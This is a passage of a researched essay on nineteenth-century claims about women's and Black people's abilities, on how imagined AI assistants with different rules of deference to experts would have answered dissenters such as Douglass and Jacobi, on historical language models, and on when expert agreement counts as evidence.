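The test had weaknesses. Lee judged the students' ability herself and relied on reputation for the men. All the men had succeeded in academic life, so the groups had too narrow a range of ability to show a weak link between skull size and intellect. The academic men and the women students had larger average skulls than the men and women measured at British Association scientific meetings. Lee noted this, but she had no measure of ability that could explain it. Her formula could be off by 3 or 4 per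 cent for a single skull.

She concluded only that there was no "marked correlation" between skull capacity and ability within either sex. She argued that there was little point in asking which sex had the larger brain relative to the body until someone found such a correlation. She also pointed out that English women's brains averaged 1,235 grams and French women's 1,142, a gap about half as large as the one Broca reported between the sexes. She asked whether anyone would therefore call English women cleverer.

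A larger study supported her. *On the Correlation of the Mental and Physical Characters in Man* (Lee, Lewenz and Pearson, 1903) found that intelligence among Cambridge graduates had a correlation of only 0.086 with head length and 0.045 with head breadth, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Head length would account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in intelligence. Modern brain scans show stronger correlations, roughly 0.2 to 0.3, between brain volume and test scores. But men and women have similar average scores despite the difference in brain size, so brain weights never justified Broca's inference.

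### Clarke and the cost of study

By the 1870s more young women were attending colleges, and physicians used the older claims about the ovaries to warn against study. Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor who had taught at Harvard, argued in *Sex in Education* (1873) that the body has a limited supply of nervous force and that a girl needs much of it in adolescence to develop her reproductive organs. He believed that if she studied as steadily as a boy, her brain would take force that those organs needed, and she might become ill or infertile. He therefore wanted girls to rest during their periods.

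Clarke based his argument on individual cases. In one, a gifted, healthy girl studied while working for her living, without easing off during her periods, and her health broke down. He blamed the lack of monthly rest. But she was doing two jobs, and he did not compare her with young men who had done the same, or with girls who had studied hard and stayed well.

Other physicians reasoned similarly. In an 1875 prize essay, a physician named Hutchins granted that a woman had as much nervous force as a man, but argued that she had to spread it over more organs, which left each one weaker. Jacobi found a double standard in such arguments. Physiologists usually described a man's reproductive system as a stimulus to the rest of his body, but treated a woman's as a drain on hers.

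The argument also helped keep women out of medicine. In 1868 Horatio Storer of Boston wrote of the "temporary insanity" of menstruation and claimed that patients would be less safe with a woman doctor at such times. In 1874 Tilt congratulated the Obstetrical Society of London on deciding, almost unanimously, not to admit women, and gave menstruation as one of the reasons. Yet midwives were already delivering babies whether or not they were menstruating, and the same volume of the *British Medical Journal* that printed his speech carried an editorial calling for better-trained midwives and admitting that the country could not do without them.

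### Jacobi's survey

The question for Harvard's 1876 Boylston Prize was whether women need mental and bodily rest during menstruation. Jacobi, a professor at the Woman's Medical College in New York, entered anonymously and became the first woman to win, according to the Becker Medical Library. She began by remarking that people who discover a limit on human powers usually look for a way around it, and give up hope only when the limit applies to a race, class or sex other than their own.

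She printed a thousand questionnaires and got 268 back. The questions covered schooling, hours of study, exercise, occupation, illness, pain and rest. Ninety-four women, or 35 per cent, had never had pain, discomfort or weakness during their periods. She concluded that 46 per cent suffered "more or less", so some women with slight trouble presumably fell into neither group.

If monthly rest protected women's health, the healthy women should have been the ones who rested, but only nine of the 94 did. Clarke's theory also predicted that the women who had studied longest would suffer most. Yet about 14 per cent of the pain-free women had studied to the age of 22 or beyond or taken professional training, against less than 9 per cent of the others. Those percentages represent just 13 and 11 women, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Healthy women may also have found it easier to stay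 in education, but the comparison still gives Clarke no support.

Jacobi then had six women measured daily for up to three months. All were students under considerable mental strain. She tracked their pulse, temperature and strength, along with the urea in their urine, which she took as a sign of how actively the body was using its nourishment. Each comparison in this table sets the days of the period against the days just before it:

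| Measure | Comparisons | Lower during the period | Higher | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscular strength | 15 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Urea | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Temperature | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Any fall in temperature was less than half a degree Fahrenheit, usually from slightly above normal. The pulse showed no consistent change. The best evidence for weakness came from the one woman who tested her strength by lifting weights, a method Jacobi trusted more than the hand-grip device the others used. She lifted slightly less during all three of her periods, but never more than 4 per cent less.

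Jacobi concluded that nothing in menstruation implied "the necessity, or even the desirability, of rest" for women in normal health. She acknowledged that many women suffered, and wanted employers to let them rest when they were in pain. She blamed much of the suffering on poor physical education, bad working conditions and, more doubtfully, long celibacy. She also thought women worked better with frequent short breaks, but saw no reason to tie the breaks to menstruation.

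The National Library of Medicine's *The Question of Rest for Women* (2014) credits her with a "sophisticated statistical analysis". Her analysis was far better evidence than Clarke's cases, but it consisted largely of counts, averages and percentages. Nearly three-quarters of the questionnaires never came back, and women with strong views may have been more likely to reply. She had trouble reaching industrial workers, whom doctors usually met only when they were sick. She had no male comparison group, and the urea readings rose and fell with study, worry and exertion as well as with the menstrual cycle. One woman's reading rose to more than 68 grams after twelve hours of severe strain, compared with a common range of 25 to 28.

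Jacobi's theory of menstruation was partly wrong. She revived the old idea that it came from surplus nourishment, which she thought built up in a wave before each period, and she rejected the view that the ovaries controlled the process. Physiologists later showed that ovarian hormones do control it, and traced the slight rise in temperature she had recorded before periods to one of those hormones. Meigs and Tilt were therefore closer to the truth about what drives the cycle. But they also claimed that the ovaries made women unfit for demanding work. Meigs had relied on statues and poems on that question, whereas Jacobi had asked 268 women about their health and habits.

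## What an assistant that deferred to experts would have told dissenters

Jacobi's survey came more than twenty years too late for a woman who wanted to know in 1855 whether she could study medicine. An AI assistant answering her that year could have used only what was already in print, and its answer would have depended on how its makers had told it to treat experts. They could have chosen among at least four designs:

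- Under the majority rule, the assistant states as true whatever most credentialed experts hold.
- Under the official-source rule, it states as true whatever the responsible public body has published.
- Under the spread rule, it reports how expert opinion divides and who disagrees.
- Under the evidence rule, it treats expert opinion as one piece of evidence and also checks the published data and reasoning.

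The table lists four questions that dissenters had reason to ask and the answers each design would probably have produced at the end of 1855. The majority-rule answers are estimates based on what experts published.

| Question | Majority rule | Official-source rule | Spread rule | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the races one species of equal ability? | Probably one species, but not equal | No official position | Divided on species; most assume a hierarchy, Tiedemann and Prichard reject it | One species is the better supported view; nobody has shown inferiority or equality |
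| Does freedom make Black people insane? | No stable answer | Yes, on the census figures | Disputed between Jarvis and the government | No good evidence that it does |
| Is a woman fit to study medicine? | No | No official position | Most physicians doubt it; some teach women | Some women are; nobody has shown that most are not |
| Is running away a disease? | No | No official position, unless a medical society counts | Cartwright thinks so; most who replied disagree | No |

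### Frederick Douglass's address

Frederick Douglass argued the dissenting side of the first question in *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*, a speech he gave to an audience of scholars on 12 July 1854, three months after *Types of Mankind* came out. Douglass had escaped from slavery in 1838 and become a well-known abolitionist speaker and newspaper editor. Two student societies invited him to speak during graduation week at Western Reserve College in Hudson, Ohio. No Black person had given the main address at a major American university's graduation before. The president, trustees and faculty objected and tried to get the graduating class to withdraw the invitation. Nearly three thousand people filled a tent to hear him, some of them hoping to see him fail, and the newspapers praised his research and logic. The speech is little known today, and Theories of Race notes that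 David Blight's biography of Douglass, almost nine hundred pages long, does not mention it.

Douglass first claimed that Black people are human, which he thought anyone could see from their speech, reason and ability to learn. He spent most of the speech arguing that Black and white people share one ancestry. He admitted that, leaving the Bible aside, nobody could prove either a single origin or several, and he asked only which side had the stronger argument.

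Douglass's best argument came from reading Morton closely. In *Crania Americana*, Morton placed the ancient Egyptians in the same race as white Americans, which left Black Africans no share in one of the oldest civilisations. Yet he described the Egyptians as brown-skinned, with rather thick lips, black curly hair and a nose that was wide and rounded at the end. Douglass said that a man who looked like that in America would have no difficulty "getting himself recognized as a negro". Morton also argued that if Solomon had married a Black daughter of Pharaoh, the historian who recorded the marriage would have mentioned her colour. Douglass replied that this assumed the ancient East shared American prejudices.

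Douglass found the same bias in the pictures, complaining that ethnologists drew the European from the finest heads and the African from the worst. He named Black contemporaries, Martin Delany among them, who looked nothing like the engravings. He argued that every kind of head could be found among Black people, which is close to what Tiedemann had concluded from the overlapping sizes of skulls. Charles Hamilton Smith, the naturalist on whom Morton had often relied, had written that "woolly haired races" had never framed a grammatical language. Douglass answered by holding up a printed grammar of Mpongwe, a language spoken around the Gabon River.

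Douglass pointed to the way people lived to explain physical differences without separate creations. On the day he landed in Ireland, nine years earlier, he had addressed more than five thousand poor people whose build, gait and expression reminded him of the plantation. Educated Irish people looked quite different. This was a rough controlled comparison of the same people in poverty and in comfort. He said that such cases proved "nothing positively" and only made it fair to ask whether conditions explained the rest.

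Parts of Douglass's speech were weak. He claimed without evidence that children inherit their intellect from their mothers, to answer people who credited the talents of mixed-race men to their white fathers. He misquoted the French traveller Denon and so lost a phrase that would have helped him, which called the African face "perhaps the original type". He also relied on Robert Latham, a British ethnologist who thought Coptic and Berber were closer to the languages of western and southern Africa than to the Semitic ones, but later linguists grouped both with the Semitic languages. So Douglass deferred to experts too, taking Latham's word on languages and Prichard's on the ancient writers, and rejecting Morton's conclusions partly on the authority of Morton's rivals.

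### What each design would have told Douglass

An assistant that followed the balance of published opinion would have told Douglass that he was probably right about humans being one species and wrong about equality. But polygenism was gaining ground in the United States, and if a few more naturalists had joined Agassiz in supporting it, the assistant would have changed its answer about species without any new evidence.

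An official-source assistant would have had nothing to repeat, because no American public body had responsibility for ethnology.

The spread rule would have done better, because its list of positions would have included Tiedemann's. Douglass said in his speech that he was "not equal" to the anatomical argument, and Tiedemann, a professor of anatomy, had published that argument in English eighteen years before. A bare list might still have annoyed Douglass, who told his audience that on this question "the neutral scholar is an ignoble man". Its usefulness would also have depended on whom the assistant's makers included. Douglass had no degree or scientific post, so a list restricted to credentialed dissenters would have left him out of a dispute in which he had just caught Morton reasoning badly.

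An assistant following the evidence rule could have checked Morton's claims against his own tables. His 1849 figures gave the Egyptians smaller skulls than his African group, so he could not rank minds by skull size and keep the Egyptians above the Africans. This would have given Douglass a stronger argument than the portraits did. The assistant would also have had to tell Douglass that he had no evidence that intellect passes through the mother, and that his case that humans were one species was good but not conclusive, because nobody could yet answer Nott's argument about time.

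### Insanity, medical study and running away

An assistant that treated official figures as true would probably have cited the 1840 and 1850 federal censuses and answered that freedom was bad for Black people's minds. The government never corrected the 1840 figures, and the 1850 census still recorded insanity about seven times as often among free Black people as among slaves. Neither census gave a cause for the difference.

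The majority rule's answer depends on how the makers count. Counting printed statements would have favoured a yes, because medical journals and asylum reports had reprinted the 1840 figures. But most of the people who had compared the returns town by town had rejected the figures, so counting only those people would have favoured a no.

Under the spread rule, the assistant would have put Jarvis, McCune Smith and the American Statistical Association on one side, and Calhoun and his census superintendent on the other. That is accurate, but a reader could easily have taken the dispute for an ordinary difference of opinion among informed people.

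Jarvis's correction would have been decisive only under the evidence rule. An entry showing more insane Black people in a town than Black residents could not be true, no matter how many officials or physicians vouched for it, and the assistant could have found such entries in the printed volumes. It would also have had reason to distrust the low figure for insanity among slaves, which probably came from their owners. It could then have said that there was no good evidence that freedom caused insanity. The figures for slaves were too poor to support that claim or the claim that slavery caused it.

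If Harriot Hunt had asked, after withdrawing from Harvard, whether a woman was fit to study medicine, a majority-rule assistant would have told her no, because most physicians seem to have believed women were unfit. An official-source assistant would have had no finding to quote, because private colleges and societies decided who could train. A spread-rule assistant would have added that some male doctors were teaching women in Philadelphia, so Hunt would have learned where to apply.

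Under the evidence rule, the assistant would have looked for a comparison between women who studied and women who rested, and found none. It would have found Meigs's two statues, and Brierre de Boismont's survey, in which most of the women who answered noticed no change in their general health. Elizabeth Blackwell's degree refuted the claim that no woman could complete the course. Hunt was also asking about herself, and Harvard could have found out whether she was fit by teaching and examining her, whatever was true of women on average.

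An assistant that deferred to the majority of experts would have done best on Cartwright's claim that enslaved people ran away because of a disease. Most of the physicians who replied to him in print disputed his evidence, so the assistant would have answered that running away was not a disease. But it would also have affirmed the claim, routinely taught in medical schools, that Black people's constitutions suited them to hot climates.

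The answer from an assistant that deferred to official sources would have depended on what counted as a responsible body. Cartwright's report was a committee's report to the Medical Association of Louisiana, a private society rather than a public body, and was not a ruling by the association itself. A designer in a hurry might still have listed a state medical association as an official source, and the assistant would then have told Douglass that his escape in 1838 was a symptom of disease.

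The evidence rule needs only Cartwright's own text, which gave no way to tell the supposed disease from the wish to be free.

### What nobody could have said in 1855

An evidence-rule assistant could have told Douglass that nobody had shown Black people to be inferior in mind, but not that anyone had shown them to be equal. The failure of the skull argument supports only the first claim. Tiedemann's measurements did not prove equality either, because he shared Morton's assumption about brain size.

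A researcher comparing the natural abilities of two groups would need people from each who had grown up with similar schooling, food and freedom, and a fair test to give them. In 1855 most Black Americans were slaves, several southern states punished people for teaching slaves to read, and nobody had a test of intelligence. Douglass saw part of the problem when he objected that writers compared Black people whose faculties were "uneducated and unimproved" with the most cultivated white men, and marvelled at the difference.

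The claim that no Black person could master a learned subject was easier to settle. Meeting James McCune Smith, or listening for two hours in the tent at Hudson, was enough to refute it. But a group's average can't be inferred from a few brilliant individuals, any more than the average white farmer's eloquence could be inferred from Daniel Webster's. An honest assistant would have had to leave the question of averages open, which would have disappointed a dissenter who wanted a plain statement that the races were equal.

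The evidence rule could also fail if its makers gave expert opinion too much weight. Expert opinion counts as evidence under the rule, and most experts believed in a hierarchy. In that case, the assistant could have noticed every flaw in Morton's reasoning and still concluded that so many experts were probably right.

### The reply that experts advise only on facts

Someone who favours deference could answer that this matters less than it seems, because experts advise on facts, and whether to free slaves or open the professions to women is a question of rights. On this view, an assistant that was wrong about the races would have been wrong only about natural history.

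Douglass ended his speech with an argument that supports this reply. He said that even if all his reasoning were unsound and his opponents could show that Black people had been created separately in Africa, nothing would follow about slavery. He argued that human rights "stand upon a common basis" because all people have the same wants and a common nature, which a separate origin would not change. On this view, a dissenter's claim to freedom did not depend on winning the ethnological debate.

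Slavery's defenders, though, used factual claims as premises. Douglass quoted the Richmond Examiner, a Virginia newspaper, which conceded that if Black people had the same right to liberty as white people, slavery was "the greatest wrong and robbery". It then denied that they had the right. Set out in steps, its argument was:

1. Every man has a right to liberty.
2. The Black slave is not a man.
3. Slavery therefore takes nothing from him that he has a right to keep.

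Abolitionists accepted the first step as firmly as the Examiner did. The two sides disagreed about the second step, which looks like a question for naturalists. So an assistant that answered only factual questions would still have supplied the premise the whole argument depended on.

An assistant that followed majority expert opinion would have rejected the Examiner's premise if taken literally, since even Agassiz counted all humans as one kind of being. But few defenders of slavery needed so extreme a claim. They could say instead that Black people were human but of lower ability and did better under a master, and most experts would have supported at least the claim of lower ability. Douglass told his audience that slaveholders had already used the doctrine of separate origins in the previous winter's congressional debates over the Nebraska bill, which dealt with slavery in the western territories.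 He said they had "duly consulted" Morton and the others, though they can only have consulted Morton's books, since he had died in 1851.

Calhoun had likewise used the insanity figures to defend slavery, and Meigs had used the ovary to argue for keeping women out of legislatures. An assistant could and should have added to every answer that the facts did not settle anyone's rights. But that would have done little against an opponent who already agreed that men have rights and wanted to know only who counted as a man, or who was fit for what.

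### Historical language models

The four designs are imaginary, but researchers have recently built historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. A reader might wonder whether one of them could answer the questions in the table directly. Three of the main English models differ considerably in size. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word.

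| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16.06 billion words, mostly British | 1875 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, almost all from books | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 1930 |

None of these models has training data that stops at 1855. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) sets its cutoff at 1875 to exclude the telephone and the electric light, but that still includes sixteen years of argument about Darwin. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that some later documents got past the filter, so Talkie can give details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Talkie also doesn't reliably answer as if it were in its own final year. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic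 field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One reply named Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor.

A deeper problem than dates is that a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so its answer to a question reflects what people of the period were likely to print after such a question. Deference requires picking out the experts and adopting their view, which can lead to a very different answer. Grigorian and Yaghoobian report that 37 per cent of TimeCapsule's training documents are parliamentary or legal, 7 per cent medical and under 2 per cent scientific.

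An invented example makes the point. Suppose that medical and scientific texts make up 9 per cent of what a model learns from, and that 80 per cent of them affirm that the races are unequal when the subject comes up. Suppose that only 40 per cent of the other texts do. If the model simply reproduces these proportions, it will affirm inequality with probability

0.09 × 0.80 + 0.91 × 0.40 = 0.436

The model would deny the hierarchy more often than not, although four-fifths of the expert texts affirmed it. An assistant that followed the expert majority would affirm it every time. With a different mix of texts, the model could be more prejudiced than the experts. In both cases, writers would influence it in proportion to how much they wrote, so a politician with many volumes of speeches would influence it more than an anatomist with one short paper.

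Who wrote the training text matters too. In TimeCapsule's, masculine pronouns appear 218 million times and feminine ones 43.7 million times, about five to one. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie to describe themselves, the answers were overwhelmingly male, and the professions they gave included "Physician". Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who have trained their own historical models, repeat a warning in *History LLMs* that what archives kept, and what libraries later scanned, can carry old hierarchies into a model. Different books produce a different voice. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes a small model whose output has the sentence structure and ironic tone of nineteenth-century women's writing, though it soon loses track of the story.

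Training a text predictor to converse moves it further from the views of any body of experts. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach Talkie to converse, then had a modern AI model grade its replies. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM by building every training answer from the words of a period passage and a short list of common words such as "the". This keeps modern vocabulary out of the training answers but does not make the model represent expert opinion, and papers of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, supply only 0.13 per cent of its text.

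Recorded answers from these models about race or women's abilities are hard to find. Levine and colleagues warn that Talkie can offend its users but print no examples on either subject. Kocur (2026) trained models on Polish text up to 1918 and reports in *Wieszcz-XIX* that they produce antisemitic statements. Grigorian and Yaghoobian mapped how closely TimeCapsule associates certain words, and found "progress" near "empire", "conquest" and "dominion", while in a modern model it sat near "improvement" and "machine". They chose to keep such associations so that historians can study them. These results show that old prejudices survive training, but not how the model would answer someone who asked whether the races were equal.

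*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the most careful test of how well models represent the past, suggests that there would be no single answer. It contains 866 questions written from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and most of the questions that people disagreed about include a description of who is answering. One question asks how much the British politician Macaulay mattered to Western education in India, and specifies that the person answering is an Indian nationalist historian of 1922, who held that Indians themselves had introduced it. A British government report of 1882 credited Macaulay, and that answer is marked wrong here, though it is just as authentic. When the researchers gave one commercial model the wrong descriptions, its score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

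Underwood and colleagues found that Talkie did best when they measured how much probability each model gave to the genuine period answer, but modern commercial systems did far better when the models had to write their own answers. On a scale where genuine period answers average 90, the best commercial system scored 71.7 on the writing tasks and the conversational version of Talkie scored 32.9. A modern model told to play an 1855 physician would therefore probably give the best imitation of one. But the researchers found that even the strongest models exaggerate whatever in old prose departs from present-day norms, for example by making female characters too pious. They also warn that published writing mostly records the experience of an elite.

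*ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) uses historical models for a purpose closer to the dissenters' problem. It has 18 models, drawing on nine centuries of text, and gives AI systems the task of tracking and predicting changes in moral views so that they do not preserve present-day blind spots. Such a series could show roughly when a belief became common in print, but Douglass could not have used it in 1854 to identify which of the beliefs around him would turn out to be blind spots.

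## When agreement among experts is evidence

As a layperson, Douglass faced experts who knew far more anatomy than he did and mostly agreed that he was wrong. Philosophers have tried to work out how much such agreement should count as evidence, and many begin with the reasons for taking it seriously.

### Why laypeople defer

Nobody can check more than a little of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could track down the evidence for any one of them, but he doesn't have time to do it for all, and he wouldn't understand some of it. He struggled with first-year calculus and doubts that he could ever follow the case for relativity. He thinks he can still rationally accept it, because he has good reason to believe that physicists have done the necessary work.

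Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists collected the data, and the team then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team reached a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson who insisted on thinking for herself about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. She can raise an objection with an expert, but only experts can judge whether it is good, and she may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems right to her. He allows her to reject an expert's view if the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. If experts disagree, she should suspend judgement where she can.

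Deference to experts goes too far when their conclusion depends on reasoning that a layperson can follow. Measuring skulls consistently took practice, so Douglass could sensibly leave it to Morton. But he didn't need to know anatomy to notice that the Egyptians Morton described would have counted as Black in America.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about what laypeople can check. His example is a prediction that the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Almost nobody can test the calculation now, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it was right. A run of such successes shows that astronomers have knowledge other people lack, and it is reasonable to give some trust to the students they train.

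### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski argues in a 2012 book on epistemic authority that a layperson who has found a trustworthy expert should set aside her own reasons. *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes her rule that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim in question.

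Deferring to an expert is attractive because it can make a layperson right more often. Suppose an expert is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a layperson is right about 60 per cent, and their mistakes are unconnected. The layperson will be right 90 per cent of the time if she always follows the expert, but only 75 per cent of the time if she keeps her own answer in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements.

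*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that the rule gives particularly bad results for people who already agree with the authority. Someone with good reasons for a belief would have to discard them on learning that an authority shares it, and would then hold the same belief with less support.

Another objection is that the rule leaves people exposed to a bad authority. If a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop trusting her. Defenders can reply that common sense alone shows that she is no longer an authority. That reply works for absurd advice, but Morton's ranking did not look absurd to most white readers in 1855.

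Zagzebski's test is whether a belief the layperson takes from the authority is more likely to survive her conscientious reflection than one she forms herself. Critics object that the test is too loosely tied to truth. They imagine a father who restores his peace of mind by refusing to believe the evidence that his son has died in a war. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) replies that he must look for the most conscientious way to resolve the conflict, and admits that it is not always obvious which way that is. A white reader who trusted Morton could have reflected honestly for years and found nothing to trouble him, because nearly everyone he respected agreed with Morton.

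Jennifer Lackey treats an expert's opinion as evidence, often weighty, to be considered along with everything else a person knows. Harriot Hunt's case shows why this can matter. She had practised medicine in Boston for years, which was evidence that a woman could do so. If she had accepted Charles Meigs as an authority under Zagzebski's rule, she would have had to set that experience aside in favour of his lecture.

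A layperson who adds an expert's judgment to her own reasons may count those reasons twice, because the expert may already have considered them. If she is overconfident, she can also bring back mistakes that the expert would have saved her from. *To preempt or not to preempt* argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. Keeping one's own reasons seems most worthwhile when they include something the expert has not taken into account, as Hunt's did.

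### What ten experts are worth

Anyone who weighs expert opinion needs some idea of how heavy it is. Probability theory gives a rule for this. Start with the odds that a claim is true. Each expert who asserts it multiplies the odds by

P(asserts it if true) ÷ P(asserts it if false)

Suppose that the odds start even and that ten experts assert the claim. The result depends on how they came to do so:

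| How the ten experts reached the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each being right 70 per cent of the time | 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |
| Nine copy the first on half of all questions and otherwise judge independently | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| Nine always copy the first | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Each would very probably assert it whether or not it was true | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |

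Each expert in the top row multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, so ten experts multiply them by about 4,800. Their combined judgment is almost certain to be right, even though none of them is especially reliable alone.

If nine of ten experts copy the first, they would repeat him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. A layperson who hears all ten has no more evidence than one who hears only the first. Goldman compares this to a guru with devoted followers. He shows that a second expert's agreement adds nothing unless that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. This holds even if the second expert agrees only 40 per cent of the time.

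If each of the nine other experts copies the first half the time, each would agree with the first 85 per cent of the time when the first is correct and 65 per cent of the time when the first is mistaken. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first expert is correct by only about 1.3. When Agassiz took a result about Native American skulls from Morton, he added little or nothing to Morton's evidence.

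In the bottom row, agreement is weak evidence even if no expert copied another. Suppose that everyone takes the claim for granted, so that each expert would assert it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false. Ten assertions then multiply the odds that it is true by (0.95 ÷ 0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7. A single dissenter would matter more than all ten, because a denial would cut the odds in half. On these numbers, Tiedemann could have outweighed ten anatomists who agreed with each other. But the numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones for 1855. A dissenter who enjoyed being contrary would also count for much less.

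Several unrelated pressures can lead experts to agree on a mistaken view. Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) gives the example of stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on excess acid for about thirty years from the mid-1950s. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies were selling antacids that patients took for years. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to show that the consensus was wrong.

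Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about copied opinions does not always hold. It could fail, for example, if a follower chose carefully whom to follow. A good naturalist who repeated Morton's results after finding him reliable would give a layperson some reason to think Morton was reliable. But according to J. Aitken Meigs, hardly anyone had checked Morton's skulls.

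Miller objects that experts who argue with one another and divide up the work usually do better than isolated ones, even though they are not independent. This is true of the 99 physicists, but Goldman's formula can allow for it. A colleague who has looked hard for mistakes in an argument is more likely to endorse it if it is sound than if it is not, so her agreement is further evidence even though she heard the argument from someone else.

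### Credentials, interests and answers to critics

A layperson cannot look up these probabilities, so philosophers have proposed tests that might help her recognise agreement that comes from knowledge. A good test should distinguish a consensus that deserves trust from the belief of most experts in 1855 that Black people were mentally inferior, or that women were unfit for study.

Expert agreement on human-caused global warming is a useful comparison. Anderson's (2011) *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* cites the historian Naomi Oreskes's 2004 survey of research papers. Three-quarters of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, a quarter took no position and none rejected it. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, put the chance that humans had caused most of the warming at 90 per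 cent or more. By 2021, it called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field in question. This ranking does not distinguish 1850s ethnology from climate science today, because it would put Agassiz at the top, alongside leading climate scientists, and Douglass at the bottom. Anderson also looks for surveys of experts, reviews of research and statements by scientific bodies, all of which climate science has. Ethnology had none of these in 1855, but hardly any science did then, so their absence gave a reader no reason to trust ethnology less than astronomy.

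Goldman and Anderson both ask whether the experts have a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a study that found that 38 per cent of published reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when the sponsor was a non-profit, but only 5 per cent did when it was a drug company. In 1855 a reader could see that Nott used his ethnology to attack abolitionists, and that male physicians might lose patients to female physicians. But Douglass and Hunt had a stake too, and Goldman's test helps only when one side is clearly more compromised.

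Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people speaking against their interests. Scientists at the oil company Exxon accurately projected global warming from the late 1970s. Among the experts of 1855, the Charleston physician who dismissed Cartwright's racial anatomy in a southern medical journal spoke against the interests of the slaveholders around him, and did so anonymously.

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a scientific community earns trust by being open to criticism. It needs public places for critics to speak, members who change their minds in response, shared standards of judgement and a fair hearing for every qualified person. Anderson offers a simpler test that a layperson can apply, which is whether someone answers objections. Suppose a man says there are no fossils linking one species to another, a palaeontologist lists a series of fossil whales, and the man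 repeats that there are none. Any listener can tell that he has not answered. He would have passed the test if he had replied that the fossils were reptiles, even though that is wrong.

The experts of 1855 had a mixed record of answering their critics. Morton answered Bachman on hybrids at length, but he never answered Tiedemann on skulls in the books he published in his lifetime. When a reviewer ridiculed Charles Meigs's theory of the ovary, Meigs replied that he had it from the highest authorities. Calhoun at first simply denied that the insanity figures contained gross errors, which a listener could recognise as no answer. His superintendent later argued that the errors would cancel out, which looked like an answer, and a reader needed arithmetic to see the flaw. The climate panel, by contrast, publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts and the replies to them.

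Anderson also distrusts people who take their case to the press or the public instead of to expert journals, as she says critics of climate science have done. That is reasonable when journal editors will consider a critic's work. In 1855 the same standard would have counted against Douglass, who spoke to the public because he had no scientific post. Whether it should count against a dissenter depends on whether the profession would have let her in.

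### Varied evidence and varied people

Miller argues that agreement is a good guide when knowledge is the best explanation for it. To reach that conclusion, a reader has to rule out luck, shared bias and a decision to present a united front. American geneticists made such a decision in 1956, when they published a joint report that hid their disagreements about safe doses of radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and that the public could not cope with uncertainty. Miller proposes three conditions, each of which can be met more or less fully:

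- the experts share standards of evidence and basic concepts;
- several kinds of evidence all seem to agree;
- the experts come from varied social backgrounds.

Experts in 1855 had few shared standards. Morton and Tiedemann drew opposite conclusions from skulls by using different statistics, Morton and Nott made incompatible arguments from fertility, and physicians disagreed about whether Black patients needed larger or smaller doses. A reader who compared these authors could have seen that they agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about the reasons. Climate scientists, by contrast, disagree about how fast the planet will warm but use the same physics of heat and the same statistical methods.

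The condition about varied evidence is harder to apply. *Types of Mankind* offered evidence from skulls, Egyptian paintings, hybrids and the distribution of animals, so a casual reader would have thought the condition satisfied. But Miller also requires that the experts not ignore contrary evidence. Morton's Egyptians had smaller skulls than his Africans, and nobody who ranked the races by brain size had explained why. A reader had to study the tables to discover this, and a mark of trustworthiness is supposed to save her that work.

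Evidence for global warming comes from thermometers, oceans and glaciers, and outsiders have checked it. Richard Muller, an American physicist who had doubted the existing temperature records, led a team that built a new one. In 2011 the team reported nearly the same warming as the earlier records.

Miller defends the condition about social background with an imaginary case. Many studies of different kinds find that second-hand smoke does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The evidence still looks varied, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. Miller wants a consensus on second-hand smoke to include smokers and non-smokers, and researchers with and without ties to the industry.

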